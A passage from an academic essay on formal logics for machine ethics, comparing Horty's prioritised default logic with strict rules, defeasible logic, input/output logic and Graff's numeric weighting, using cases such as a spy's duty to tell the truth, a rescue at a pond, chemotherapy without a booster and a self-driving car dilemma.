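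The argument against a learning system relies mainly on the form of life. A machine may match all our examples by tracking some other similarity, and then diverge in an untested case, like Wittgenstein's pupil. In principle a person could do this too, but McDowell does not think we should worry about it, since our confidence in each other rests on the life we share. A machine lacks that background, so our confidence in it has to come mostly from tests, which are less informative the more a new situation differs from the ones we tried. This supports Graff's conclusion that we can't rely on such machines everywhere, but it doesn't show that they can't pick out what matters.

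### The spy at the doctor's

Gryz, who recommends default logic for moral machines, finds a related limit in it. Tom is a spy. As a human being he ought to tell the truth, but spies routinely lie, and people don't expect otherwise. If a designer enters both considerations as unranked defaults, the theory has two extensions, one in which Tom ought to tell the truth and one in which he has no such duty. Having two extensions seemed right for Nixon but seems wrong for Tom, because his being a spy is more relevant than his being human.

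Ranking the spy default higher would fix this, but it would also permit Tom to lie to his doctor about his health, or to his wife about collecting their son from school. Gryz concludes that the right priority depends on context, and that nobody can codify context and relevance in a logic and implement them in software.

Horty's logic does allow priorities to vary with context. Suppose someone asks Tom a question, and the facts include that he can't both lie and tell the truth. The defaults might be

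- δ₁: asked → truth
- δ₂: spy → lie
- δ₃: work → d₁ ≺ d₂
- δ₄: private → d₂ ≺ d₁

"Work" means that the question bears on Tom's spying, and "private" that it bears on his personal life. (Gryz says only that Tom need not tell the truth. An exclusion would express this better than a duty to lie, but the difficulty is the same.) When a border guard asks the purpose of his trip, the question bears on his work, and the only proper scenario is {δ₂, δ₃}, in which he lies. When his doctor asks about his headaches, the question is private, and the only proper scenario is {δ₁, δ₄}, in which he tells the truth.

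Now the doctor asks Tom how he got a bullet wound. The question is both private and about his work, so the two rankings conflict, and the theory again has two extensions. A designer could add a default to rank δ₃ against δ₄, but even in the easier cases someone had to enter "work" or "private" among the facts. A machine can check fairly easily whether the person asking is a doctor. If all the premises are this plain, the designer will need a great many defaults, because a doctor may be an enemy agent and a border guard may be an old friend asking after Tom's mother. With premises like "the question bears on his work", a few defaults cover many more cases, but deciding whether such a premise is true requires the judgement of relevance that Gryz thought was missing. Context-dependent priorities give the right answer once someone has described the context in the right terms, so Gryz's problem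 moves from ranking the defaults to describing the context.

The same problem affects what a machine retrieves from memory. As Gryz points out, people don't go through everything they know one fact at a time. The relevant facts come to mind, and introspection doesn't reveal how. Gryz therefore expects moral machines to work only in "microworlds", environments that designers can define and describe fully, and adds that only testing an actual system could show how well they work there. Graff makes a similar allowance for limited domains, but Gryz reaches this view without any claim about forms of life.

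### Taking the facts from somewhere else

A defender of default logic can accept all this and reply that nobody should expect a logic to find the relevant facts. Classical logic doesn't find the premises of a proof either. A camera and a learned model could supply "a child is in danger" or "this question is private", and the defaults would then determine what follows. Hooker and his co-authors divide the work similarly, assigning questions of fact to machine learning. Even McDowell's account allows this division, because he explains a virtuous act in two stages. The person first sees one fact as salient, then uses it as a premise in her practical reasoning, and defaults could model this second stage.

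The role this leaves for the defaults depends on what the learned model identifies. If it identifies only the salient fact, it has already resolved the conflict, and Horty's priorities are unnecessary. If it identifies everything that might matter, the priorities are needed, but so are labels such as "private". A practical design would probably fall in between. At the pond, the model could identify the promise, the danger and whether a lifeguard has arrived, and the defaults could then rank or exclude the reasons. The machine would still have a record of the outweighed promise, but much of its moral skill would lie in the learned model.

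Language models respond to context without anyone having codified relevance for them, which makes it harder to maintain that software can't. The evidence that they recognise what is morally relevant is mixed. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) found that several models did significantly worse than people when irrelevant details surrounded the morally salient features. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026) found that eight newer models listed much the same features with and without distracting material. The later test measures whether a model's answers are stable, not whether they are correct, so a model that gave generic answers could pass it. In both experiments, someone had already put the scene into words.

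It is also hard to tell whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the "facsimile problem". For a component that only supplies facts to a default theory, this problem matters less than whether its reports are accurate in unfamiliar situations. If the component reports a drowning child as a child playing in the water, the rescue default is never triggered, and the machine goes on to its lecture even though it has applied every default correctly.

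## Whether exceptions can be listed in advance

Even if the learned model's output is correct about the promise, the danger and the lifeguard, Horty and Hooker disagree about which rules should turn those facts into a verdict. If strict rules with their exceptions written in can always give the same verdicts as a default theory, the choice between them may be only a matter of convenience. For a theory as small as the lecturer's, we can check directly whether the verdicts match.

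### The pond in strict rules

Her theory has two defaults, "promise → teach" and "danger → save". The rescue default ranks higher, and she cannot do both. Writing ⊃ for the classical "if... then", a designer could replace the theory with

- danger ⊃ save
- promise ∧ ¬danger ⊃ teach

The two facts allow four situations, and both versions give the same result in each. They return "teach" if there is a promise and no danger, and "save" if a child is in danger, whether or not the lecturer has promised anything. If there is no promise and no danger, neither version returns an act. The condition ¬danger therefore has the same effect as the priority it replaced.

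The verdicts match only if the facts establish whether a child is in danger. If they leave this open, then given a promise, the default theory yields "teach" and the strict rules yield no verdict. The usual remedy is a closed-world assumption, which treats a statement as false unless the facts include it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a database from which we can infer that there is no flight at a certain time because none is listed. The remedy brings back a presumption, since "no child is in danger" can be withdrawn when a new fact is added. But the machine makes this presumption before it applies the rules, much as Alchourrón's speaker relies on unstated assumptions, and the rules themselves remain classical.

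### A lifeguard and a cramp

Now add the lifeguard who already has hold of the child, and then the cramp that stops him. The symbol ∨ means "or".

| Step | Default theory | Strict rules |
|---|---|---|
| Start | promise → teach<br>danger → save (ranked higher) | danger ⊃ save<br>promise ∧ ¬danger ⊃ teach |
| Lifeguard | Add: lifeguard → Out(d₂) | danger ∧ ¬lifeguard ⊃ save<br>promise ∧ (¬danger ∨ lifeguard) ⊃ teach |
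| Cramp | Add: cramp → Out(d₃) | danger ∧ (¬lifeguard ∨ cramp) ⊃ save<br>promise ∧ (¬danger ∨ (lifeguard ∧ ¬cramp)) ⊃ teach |

The four facts can combine into sixteen situations, and the two versions agree in all of them but require different work. The designer of the default theory adds two lines and changes none, while the designer of the strict rules rewrites both rules twice. The strict rule about promises now includes a condition about a lifeguard's cramp. If the lecturer had nine other commitments that give way to a rescue, the strict rules for those commitments would need the same changes.

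A careful designer would avoid most of this by introducing new terms. Writing ≡ for "if and only if", the rules become

- covered ≡ lifeguard ∧ ¬cramp
- needed ≡ danger ∧ ¬covered
- needed ⊃ save
- promise ∧ ¬needed ⊃ teach

The cramp now affects only the first line, and the ten rules about commitments stay as they were. In *The Comparative Linguistics of Knowledge Representation*, Gogic, Kautz and colleagues (1995) found more generally that adding new variables increases what certain formalisms can effectively express.

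New terms also keep the strict rules short when exceptions have exceptions of their own. Ten simple exceptions to the promise rule add only ten conditions, and the default version would need ten extra defaults. But if each exception has its own exception, and the designer may use only plain rules with "and" in their conditions and no new terms, each combination that leaves the promise binding needs its own rule. Each of the ten exceptions can be either absent or cancelled, so this takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rules. With a new term for each exception, the designer needs only ten definitions and one rule, compared with 21 defaults in the default version. The table of stored answers is the only version that always grows quickly, since it doubles with every new fact and has more than a billion rows for thirty facts.

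### Promises that depend on each other

A designer can produce these definitions mechanically by writing, for each conclusion in a logic program, that it holds if and only if the conditions of at least one rule for it hold. Logicians call the result the program's completion. *Canonical Logic Programs are Succinctly Incomparable with Propositional Formulas* (2014) notes that the completion's size is polynomial in the program's size, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the program's size.

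Completion gives wrong answers when rules support one another in a circle. Suppose Ann has promised to attend a meeting if Bob has to attend, and Bob has made the same promise about Ann:

```
attend(ann) ← attend(bob)
attend(bob) ← attend(ann)
```

Nothing else requires Ann or Bob to attend, so the program's only answer set is empty and neither has to. Under the completion, Ann has to attend if and only if Bob does, which also holds if both have to. To exclude that possibility, the designer adds a "loop formula", under which neither has to attend unless something outside the circle requires one of them to.

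For two people this takes one formula. If twenty colleagues have all made such promises to each other, each of the 1,048,555 possible groups of two or more is a loop. *Differentiable Logic Programming for Distant Supervision* (2024) notes that, in general, the number of loops may be exponential in the number of basic statements.

Even so, the explosion comes from this method of translation. *Characterising equilibrium logic and nested logic programs* (2009) describes Rachel Ben-Eliyahu and Rina Dechter's method, which takes only polynomial time for a restricted class of programs. Programs like Ann and Bob's, in which each rule has a single conclusion, are in that class. For richer programs, the methods the paper surveys either restrict what a designer may write or lead to an exponential increase in the worst case.

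### Short theories and quick answers

Default logic allows any formula as a premise or a conclusion, which makes it harder to query and to translate. To check whether an act belongs to every extension, a task called skeptical inference, a program may have to search through the possible sets of defaults. For each set, it has to work out what follows classically, which can require another search. In the "polynomial hierarchy", a problem's level reflects how many searches are nested inside one another. Classical propositional inference is on the first level. Georg Gottlob proved in 1992 that skeptical inference in propositional default logic is on the second level, and is as hard as any problem of its type there.

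Restricting the theory to normal defaults, as Horty does, does not remove the difficulty, since Stillman (1992) proved the same result for normal theories in *The Complexity of Propositional Default Logics*. Adding priorities can increase the complexity. Rintanen, in *Complexity of Prioritized Default Logics*, studied three ways of adding them to Reiter's logic and placed the resulting systems on the second and third levels of the polynomial hierarchy. Horty's method was not among the three, so these results are only a guide to how much complexity his priorities might add.

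In *Space Efficiency of Propositional Knowledge Representation Formalisms*, Cadoli, Donini and colleagues (2000) used these differences in difficulty to prove a result about size. No translation into classical logic keeps every default theory to polynomial size while preserving its skeptical conclusions, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. A collapse would mean that beyond some level extra nesting makes no difference, which most specialists think very unlikely. The result holds even if the translation may take unlimited time and use new vocabulary, and a circuit of polynomial size may rephrase each question before it reaches the translated theory.

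The proof uses cases in which the theory depends only on the length of the question, and all the difficulty is in the question itself. Preparing the theory in advance doesn't help, because the same prepared theory has to serve every question of that length. A short prepared theory would in effect reduce two nested searches to one for all those questions.

Default logic can sometimes describe the same possibilities in less space than classical logic. Suppose someone wants either a sandwich or a salad, and either water or cola. In classical logic, a full description also has to rule out having both foods and having both drinks. Cadoli and colleagues use this example for circumscription, John McCarthy's nonmonotonic logic for reasoning only about the situations with as little out of the ordinary as possible. Defaults that presume each item absent also make these exclusions unnecessary, and they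 produce four extensions, one for each possible lunch. This saves only two short clauses, but the theorem implies that the saving is enormous for some theories.

The result assumes that the language is propositional and that the questions are no longer than the theory. Gogic and colleagues used a stricter test, in which the original and its translation must describe exactly the same possible situations. Cadoli and colleagues report that default logic is more compact than circumscription by that test too, but they object that the test separates notations that take up equal space, such as ordinary propositional logic and a version in which every formula has to begin with "x₁ and". Their own comparison holds the facts fixed, whereas a moral machine has fixed rules and changing facts. This difference can't make translation easier, because a translation that works for any facts must also work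 for fixed ones.

The translated rules may still be slow to use. If every relevant fact is known to be true or false, a machine can just evaluate the conditions. If some are unknown, it has to do classical inference, which is hard in the worst case. A designer who wants guaranteed speed must restrict the rules further, and Cadoli and colleagues cite their own earlier work showing that translating many fragments of default logic into such restricted rules takes more than polynomial space. In general, a default theory is compact and easy to amend but can be slow to query, while strict rules can be fast but may be very large.

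I doubt the theorem matters much for the lecturer, because it describes the worst case and her theory is far from it. But it does refute the claim that one can turn any default theory into strict rules without any drawback.

### A logic that gives up some conclusions

Designers can also have rules that are compact, easy to amend and quick to query, if they accept a weaker logic. Defeasible logic, as Maher, in *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity*, sets it out, has facts, a superiority relation that ranks rules, and three kinds of rule:

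- Strict rules hold without exception, as in "emus are birds".
- Defeasible rules hold unless there is contrary evidence that is at least as strong, as in "birds typically fly".
- Defeaters can block a conclusion but never support one. That an animal is heavy casts doubt on whether it flies, but does not establish that it can't.

To conclude that a statement holds defeasibly, a reasoner needs a supporting rule whose premises already hold. The opposite statement must also not follow from the facts and strict rules. Every rule for the opposite must either have a premise that fails or be overridden by a stronger rule supporting the statement.

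The lecturer's theory could have the defeasible rules "promise ⇒ teach" and "danger ⇒ save". In this logic, rules compete only when one's conclusion is the negation of the other's, so the designer has to add the strict rule "save → ¬teach" and rank it above the promise rule. The theory then concludes that when a child is in danger, she ought to save the child and not teach. The lifeguard is naturally represented by a defeater, "lifeguard ⇝ ¬save", which blocks "save" so that the promise rule applies again. To handle the cramp, the designer adds a rule from the danger and the cramp to "save" and ranks it above the defeater, without changing any existing rule.

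Maher proves that a program can find all the conclusions of a propositional theory in time proportional to the theory's length. His algorithm simplifies the theory and collects conclusions as it goes, without constructing the alternative sets that default logic has to compare. By contrast, default logic is hard to query even when each fact is a single statement or its negation and the defaults have a very simple form.

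Defeasible logic is faster than default logic but draws fewer conclusions. If two unranked rules conflict, default logic has an extension for each, but defeasible logic draws neither conclusion. Its conclusions are single statements, so it can't conclude that Sartre's student ought either to fight or to stay with his mother. It also leaves circles like Ann and Bob's undecided, because it can't establish that a conclusion supported only by itself is unprovable.

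The linear result covers only propositional rules. A rule such as "everyone ought to wear a mask" is shorthand for one rule per person, and Maher's example of five rules about birds becomes nine rules when there are two birds. *Rethinking Defeasible Reasoning* (2020) describes a variant for large collections of rules. This variant is also linear for propositional theories but exponential for arbitrary ones.

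Defeasible logic also weakens the argument from size against strict rules. A standard result in complexity theory is that any polynomial-time calculation can be converted into a circuit of polynomial size. Strict rules with enough new terms can describe that circuit, so a designer who needs only the verdicts of propositional defeasible logic can have them in classical form without an explosion in size. People would probably find the strict rules much harder to read.

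### Pandemic guidance and a refused examination

Dennis and Perea del Olmo, in *A Defeasible Logic Implementation of Ethical Reasoning*, tried this logic on two cases. They added Horty's "ought" and wrote the system in Prolog, a logic programming language. Their rules for Covid-19 are:

- Everyone ought to get vaccinated, but someone whose health rules out the vaccine has no such obligation.
- Everyone ought to wear a face mask, unless they have an exemption.
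- An unvaccinated person ought not to go to work or to the pub.
- For key workers, a defeater blocks the obligation to stay away from work.

Ms C. and Ms L. are both unvaccinated. Ms C. is a key worker and can't have the vaccine for health reasons. The program concludes that Ms C. ought to wear a mask and stay away from the pub. It concludes that Ms L. ought to do both of these things, and also get vaccinated and stay away from work.

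Dennis and Perea del Olmo argue that keeping the exceptions apart from the general rules helps the people affected by the system understand it. Designers can also add exceptions without altering earlier rules, which matters when guidance changes quickly. Both points seem right, but this example does not need a nonmonotonic logic. Four strict rules with three added conditions, one for each exception, give Ms C. and Ms L. the same obligations as the program's seven rules and three rankings.

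The second case has longer chains of rules. Mrs A. is 88 and in hospital with severe anaemia, which may be the result of bleeding in her stomach. If so, she could die without treatment, but she refuses any examination. The program presumes that anaemia means bleeding and that bleeding will be fatal. It infers that the doctor ought to treat her, ought therefore to examine her, and ought to obtain her consent for both. A refusal normally blocks the duty to treat. Anaemia can affect judgement, however, so a further rule presumes that she is not in her right mind, which cancels the refusal and requires the doctor to consult her next of kin. The program ran on three variations:

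| What the doctor knows | What the program concludes |
|---|---|
| The diagnosis only | Obtain consent, examine, treat, consult the next of kin |
| She has refused | The same |
| She has refused and has a living will | No obligations |

A living will records a patient's advance decisions about treatment. The program applies a rule that anyone with a living will is in her right mind, so her refusal counts again. This rule gets the reason wrong. A living will matters because the patient made her decisions while she was in her right mind, and it is no evidence that she still is. The verdict may still be right, so even a system built from explicit reasons can reach an acceptable conclusion for a bad reason.

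Dennis and Perea del Olmo are more concerned about the order of the doctor's actions. In the first variation the program lists consent and examination side by side, although consent has to come first and the duty to examine depends on whether Mrs A. gives it. They considered making consent a premise of the examination rule. But the program then needs a separate rule requiring the doctor to seek consent, and it no longer represents that this duty arises from the duty to examine. A referee suggested adding time points to the statements, which would work but would make the rules harder to follow.

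Dennis and Perea del Olmo met a different problem when they tried to formalise the debate over vaccine passports. Suppose a government ought to enable international travel, and vaccine passports would enable it. In their logic, it doesn't follow that the government ought to introduce them. They would like a rule that if X brings about Y, and someone ought to bring about Y, then that person ought to do X. As it stands, that rule is too broad, because abolishing border controls would also enable travel, and the government would be obliged to do that too unless a stronger rule defeated the obligation.

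Strict rules would not help with either problem, because neither is about exceptions. Dennis and Perea del Olmo also acknowledge an "ethical knowledge engineering problem", which is that the conclusions are ethical only if someone has specified the rules and priorities correctly. They attribute this problem to every top-down approach.

### The exceptions nobody wrote down

Specifying the rules correctly would include listing their exceptions, and that list may be endless. This is the qualification problem again, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes met in the 1960s when they tried to describe actions to a computer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a complete list is impractical because it would make every rule extremely cumbersome and because there are exceptions we have not yet encountered and may not be able to imagine.

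In *Know your exceptions*, Sacco, Bozzato and Kutz describe the difficulty as a dilemma, taken from philosophers' work on scientific laws that hold "other things being equal". If we add a specific list of exceptions to a rule, the rule is probably false, because the list will have left something out and a single missing case refutes a universal rule. If we add "unless something interferes" instead, the rule is close to trivial. For example, "You ought to keep your promises except when you ought not to" is true but useless to a machine.

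How serious this is depends on why the rule has exceptions. Sacco and colleagues distinguish rules that are incomplete, because we don't know enough to account for all their exceptions, from rules we have deliberately simplified, because we prefer a shorter rule to a precise one we could state. The pandemic guidance seems closer to the second kind. Officials decided who was exempt, so a designer could copy the exemptions and have a complete list until officials changed them. Nobody decided the exceptions to keeping promises, and we discover some only when a new case arises.

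In Horty's logic, the lecturer doesn't have to check for exceptions, but an exception has no effect unless someone has connected it to the rule. Suppose the lecture hall is on fire and the machine has this information, but its theory contains nothing about fires. The promise default still applies, so the machine concludes that she ought to teach. The strict rules give the same result, because a translation that matches the default theory in every situation also reproduces its mistakes.

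General knowledge can cover many exceptions at once. If the theory includes the facts that fires, floods and strikes close a building and that nobody can teach in a closed building, the default fails in all three cases without a separate exception for each. A designer of strict rules can use the same knowledge by adding the condition that the building is open, but with either approach someone has to supply that knowledge.

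Hooker's principles do not depend on lists of exceptions. A plan to lecture in a burning hall would fail on utility alone, even if nobody had thought of such a case before. This helps the person who evaluates the rules, but if none of the rules approved for the machine mentions fire, the machine is no better off than the others.

The two versions differ once someone discovers the missing exception. Suppose the fire brigade closes the hall and someone adds "not teach" to the facts. In the default theory, the promise default now conflicts with the facts, so it no longer binds, and the rest of the theory works as before. The strict rules still imply "teach", which contradicts the new fact. In classical logic, everything follows from that contradiction until someone finds and repairs the faulty rule.

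## Whether default logic yields the right obligations

A default theory can go wrong even when it includes every exception. If Horty's definitions derive bad obligations from sound principles, his theory fails both as a model of moral reasoning and as a source of verdicts. The main objections concern the priority order on the defaults and the step that derives obligations from an extension.

### Obligations that hold on a condition

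On Horty's account, the lecturer ought to do whatever acts the extension contains. Some obligations are conditional, such as "if a child is in danger, she ought to save the child". In *Beyond reasons and obligations*, Knoks and Streit express these by adding the condition to the facts and seeing which obligations follow.

An extension contains the facts as well as the conclusions drawn from them. If we add "she breaks her promise" to the facts, it belongs to every extension, which wrongly implies that if she breaks her promise, she ought to break it. Restricting obligations to acts, as we did earlier, does not help, because breaking a promise is an act. We would need the stricter rule that only acts the facts leave open can be obligatory.

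Defaults about what normally happens cause more trouble. Suppose the lecturer's theory includes the prediction that she will miss her train if she teaches. Her promise leads by default to "teach", and "teach" leads to "miss the train". Both are in the extension and the facts settle neither, so the theory implies that she ought to miss her train. A designer could leave predictions out, but the ability to reason about what normally happens was one of the best arguments for using default logic.

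We could instead write the "ought" into the moral defaults, as in "promise → O(teach)", but not into the predictions, so that neither facts nor predictions become obligations. Graff does this in a paper in *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (2023), edited by Maranhão, Peterson and colleagues. His defaults have conclusions such as "the car ought to steer to the side", so he uses the logic to reason about moral statements rather than to define them.

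This change has drawbacks. At the pond, "teach" and "save" clashed because the lecturer could not do both. O(teach) and O(save) clash only if we bring back the principles of deontic logic that produced the original contradiction. The change also breaks chains of duties. Suppose that anyone who teaches ought to have the hall unlocked. Horty's version derives teaching from the promise, and unlocking the hall from teaching. In the new version the default is "teach → O(unlock)", and an obligation to teach does not trigger it, because its premise is that she actually teaches. That may be an advantage if she is going to stay in bed, but the designer has to decide the matter and add a rule. Horty's version is simpler and works well enough when all the defaults are moral ones and the acts are still open.

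### What to do after breaking a duty

People often fail to do what they ought, and some moral rules cover what they should do next. Logicians call these contrary-to-duty norms. Roderick Chisholm published the standard example in 1963:

- You ought to go and help your neighbours.
- If you go, you ought to tell them you are coming.
- If you don't go, you ought not to tell them you are coming.
- You don't go.

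A machine with rules only for ideal behaviour might stay at home and still tell the neighbours that help is coming. Parent (2011), in *Moral particularism in the light of deontic logic*, adds that the example supports Dancy's holism. Your duty to go is normally a reason to tell the neighbours you are coming, but not when you stay at home.

Parent finds that Horty's theory handles such cases, though Horty did not design it for them. The defaults are "go", which has no premise, "go → tell" and "not go → not tell", all unranked. If the facts leave open whether you go, the only proper scenario contains the first two defaults, so you ought to go and to tell them. If the facts include that you don't go, they contradict the default "go", and nothing establishes the premise of "go → tell". Only "not go → not tell" then applies, so you ought not to tell them. The theory also handles a longer series,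 in which you ought not to break a promise, ought to apologise if you break it, and ought to be ashamed if you break it and don't apologise.

After the breach, however, "go" is no longer in the extension. Parent holds that the original duty remains in force, but his own alternative to Horty's theory also drops it, because both systems return only obligations that fit the settled facts. This suits an agent deciding what to do next, but not someone who wants to know whether you owe your neighbours an apology. A program would have to look for that answer among the triggered defaults, as with the lecturer's outweighed promise.

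### Chemotherapy without the booster

Parent's theory and Horty's give different verdicts in some cases with three norms. In Parent's example, a cancer patient is due for chemotherapy. Keeping to the schedule gives the treatment its best chance, but it can destroy so many white blood cells that an infection becomes life-threatening. A patient who has the treatment should therefore also have a drug that protects these cells. Postponing is second best. If "case" stands for the patient's medical data, the defaults are

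- δ₁: case → not chemo
- δ₂: case → chemo
- δ₃: chemo → booster

with δ₁ < δ₂ < δ₃. If the booster is available, both theories require the chemotherapy and the booster. Now suppose the patient is allergic to the booster, so the facts include "no booster".

On Horty's theory the only proper scenario is {δ₂}, so the patient ought to have chemotherapy without protection. The facts rule out the booster, and δ₂ still outranks δ₁. (Parent uses a fuller version of Horty's definition, under which a default that contradicts the facts cannot defeat another. On the shorter definition given earlier, "booster" and "no booster" together entail everything, including "not chemo". δ₃ therefore defeats δ₂, and there is no proper scenario at all.)

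Parent's variant belongs to input/output logic, which represents a norm as a pair of a condition and an obligation. Horty's full definition builds a scenario up from the facts, while Parent starts with all the norms and removes just enough of them to avoid a contradiction:

1. Find the largest sets of norms whose obligations are consistent with the facts. Here they are {δ₂} and {δ₁, δ₃}, since δ₃ requires nothing if there is no chemotherapy.
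2. Discard any set whose obligations are only part of what another set yields. Both sets survive this step.
3. Compare the remaining sets by priority. {δ₁, δ₃} is better because it contains δ₃, which outranks δ₂.
4. Remove norms that make no difference to the result, which leaves {δ₁}.

The doctor therefore ought to postpone. Giving the treatment would create an even more important obligation that the doctor cannot meet.

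Horty suggested answering Parent by writing the norms as commands with no premise, such as "see to it that if there is chemotherapy, there is a booster". Since the booster is impossible, this command counts against the chemotherapy, and Horty's theory also yields "postpone". But such commands can be contraposed, with odd results. In an example from Jörg Hansen, you ought to wear a raincoat if it rains and your best suit if it doesn't, but your suit is in the laundry. Rewritten as commands, these norms imply that it is raining and that you ought to wear a raincoat, whatever the weather.

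Parent's variant also has difficulties. In another of his examples, you ought to go to a birthday party, and if you go, you ought to tell the organisers in advance. The second norm is more important, but it is now too late to tell them. On both theories, you should still go. Suppose we add a weak reason to stay at home, such as saving the bus fare, so that the case has the same form as the chemotherapy case. On Parent's variant, you now ought to stay at home, even though the bus fare matters less than the party and the missed message was not enough on its own to keep you at home. On Horty's theory, you still ought to go.

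It is hard to see why the bus fare should make that difference. In the chemotherapy case, the natural reason to postpone treatment is the danger of having it unprotected, which none of the three defaults expresses. If the designer adds "no booster → not chemo" and ranks it above δ₂, Horty's theory yields the right verdict. But this requires the designer to notice the danger, which Parent's variant detects automatically from the norm about boosters.

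Parent also describes a case about belief in which Horty's theory does better than Parent's own variant. Beth is a new Microsoft employee. By default, Microsoft employees are millionaires. A stronger default is that new employees have less than half a million dollars, and the strongest is that Beth has half a million. We should conclude only that she has half a million. On Parent's variant we also conclude that she is a millionaire, because the strongest default removes the middle one, which would otherwise block the weakest. Parent takes this as further evidence that reasons for action and reasons for belief work differently, although Dancy and Horty treat them alike. If he is right, a machine that reasons about both what is true and what to do may need two logics.

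### Two friends against one promise

A priority order also prevents weak reasons from adding up. Suppose you have promised to do something that will upset two of your friends. The promise outweighs either friend's disappointment, but perhaps not both together. In Horty's theory, the promise default defeats each friend's default separately, so you ought to keep the promise no matter how many friends that upsets. Horty points out this limitation.

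The designer can add a default whose premise is that both friends will be upset, and rank it above the promise. This works for two friends, but ten friends form 1,013 groups of two or more, and every group whose disappointment outweighs the promise might need its own default. A premise such as "at least two friends will be upset" would cover all these groups, but only if the friends' disappointments are equally serious.

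Graff's numeric default logic replaces the priority order with numbers on propositions and defaults. He arranges them in a graph, where the values combine in two ways:

- The value of a proposition depends on the sum of the defaults for and against it, with those against it counted as negative.
- The value of a default depends on its premise multiplied by anything that strengthens or weakens the default.

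We conclude that a proposition is true if its sum is above an upper threshold, and false if its sum is below a lower threshold. Otherwise we conclude nothing. We use multiplication to model reasons that affect other reasons. An "attenuator" multiplies a default by a number between 0 and 1, and an "intensifier" by a number above 1. A "disabler" multiplies it by 0, which has the same effect as Horty's Out.

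In Graff's worked example, two pedestrians crossing against a red light step in front of a self-driving car. The car can hit them or steer into the guardrail and injure its passenger. Graff assumes, purely for illustration, that harm to the pedestrians counts for less because they broke a traffic rule.

| Reason | Starting value | Multiplied by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to the pedestrians, for steering | 1.0 | 0.4, because they broke a rule | 0.4 |
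| Harm to the passenger, against steering | −1.0 | 0.8, because the passenger is one person against two | −0.8 |

The sum is −0.4, so with both thresholds at zero the car ought not to steer. If the pedestrians had crossed on green, their reason would have stayed at 1.0, the sum would have been 0.2, and the car ought to have steered.

The two pedestrians still share a default here. We can add up their claims without writing a default for the group by giving each pedestrian a separate default worth 0.4 and leaving the passenger's at −1.0. Two pedestrians then contribute 0.8, which is not enough to outweigh the passenger's default, but three contribute 1.2, so the car ought to steer.

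Numbers can also represent how likely or severe a harm is, and they change how one reason strengthens another. In Horty's logic, a reason strengthens a default by ranking it above another particular default, whereas in Graff's it makes the default stronger relative to every other default. Graff's approach seems right for a close friend's suffering, which counts for more without our having to list everyone we are comparing the friend with.

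But a graph with fixed numbers has only one extension. Graff proved that his system can reproduce each extension of a restricted class of Horty's theories, but a theory with two extensions needs two sets of numbers. If Sartre's student has equally strong reasons on each side, they sum to zero and the graph yields no conclusion, not even that he ought to do one or the other. The graph also cannot contain loops, so it cannot yet represent two acts that exclude each other, as in the pond example. Graff adds that contrary-to-duty norms don't fit easily into the system either.

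Because the graph resembles a neural network, Graff suggests learning the weights from people's verdicts by gradient descent. A program using this method works out how a small change in each weight would affect its error, then adjusts the weights to reduce that error. But some functions in the graph jump from 0 to 1 and are flat everywhere else, so a small change in a weight usually has no effect and doesn't show which way to adjust it. In 2023 Graff called such training an "uncertain aspiration". Graff's thesis later sketched a procedure for it.

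### Other ways to weigh reasons

Addition is only one way to combine weights. Knoks, Shao and colleagues, in *A Principle-based Analysis for Numerical Balancing*, compare six. If the promise has a weight of 10 and each friend's disappointment has a weight of 6 (both numbers are invented), the six rules give these verdicts on the promise:

| Rule | One friend | Two friends |
|---|---|---|
| Add up each side | Keep it | Break it |
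| Multiply the weights on each side | Keep it | Break it |
| Compare the strongest reason on each side | Keep it | Keep it |
| Add up each side, ignoring weights of 7 or less | Keep it | Keep it |
| Require one side to be more than twice the other | Either | Either |
| Require more than 8 in favour, whatever is against | Keep it | Keep it |

Of the six rules, comparing the strongest reasons is the closest to using a priority order. It is also the only one that satisfies Union Monotony, the principle that if two sets of reasons each support a verdict, so does the combined set. Addition violates this principle in the example of the two friends, because the promise outweighs either friend alone but not both together. Anyone who accepts that verdict must therefore reject Union Monotony, even though it looks harmless.

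Addition satisfies a different principle, that removing two equal and opposite reasons never changes the verdict. Comparing the strongest reasons violates this principle, because when a tied pair at the top is removed, the remaining reasons can favour one side. Multiplication has a worse defect, since a weight below 1 reduces the product, so an extra reason for keeping the promise can count against keeping it.

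Other systems distinguish reasons by their role. Knoks and Streit rank reasons by priority, without numbers, but separate reasons that require an act from reasons that merely justify one. In their example, Alice and Bob are trapped in a collapsing building. You can easily save either of them, but if you save both you will lose your legs. Most people would say that you must save at least one, that saving both would be admirable, and that you may keep your legs. A single "ought" cannot express all of this. Knoks and Streit work out what you ought to do from the requiring reasons alone, so you ought to save both. They use all the reasons to work out what you must do. Since the reason to keep your legs can excuse you from one of the rescues, you must save Alice or Bob but need not save both.

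*Balancing for Agent Decision Making through Argumentation* (Yu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) formalises a related theory by the philosopher Chris Tucker, which gives each reason two numerical weights. The justifying weight helps make an act permissible, and the requiring weight helps make its alternatives impermissible. An act is permissible if, compared with each alternative, its justifying weight is at least as great as that alternative's requiring weight.

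Suppose a child is trapped in a burning building. You can rescue them and suffer severe burns, stand and watch, or leave to meet a friend at a café as you promised. Compared with the rescue, watching is permissible, because avoiding the burns has a justifying weight of 500 and saving the child has a requiring weight of only 100. Compared with going to the café, watching has no justifying weight, since you avoid the burns either way, and the promise has a requiring weight of 25. Watching is therefore impermissible, but the rescue and going to the café are both permissible. A priority order on defaults cannot easily represent this, because avoiding the burns matters when watching is compared with the rescue but not when it is compared with going to the café.

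### Weights and scores

The Andersons' medical programs also gave duties numerical weights and added them up, which raises the question of whether these newer systems still model moral reasoning or only calculate a score. Graff's graph keeps much of the structure of reasons. Every element stands for a proposition or a default, and someone who asks why the car did not steer can find the passenger's injury, the pedestrians' injuries and the traffic violation in the graph, each with its own role.

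The sizes of the numbers are harder to justify. In Horty's logic, people can give reasons for a ranking and argue about it. In Graff's example, the traffic violation explains why the pedestrians count for less, but not why the multiplier is 0.4 instead of 0.7. Any value below 0.8 gives the same verdict, so a program trained only on that verdict could learn any of them. We could not then treat the learned number as a measure of how much the violation matters to the people who supplied the verdicts.

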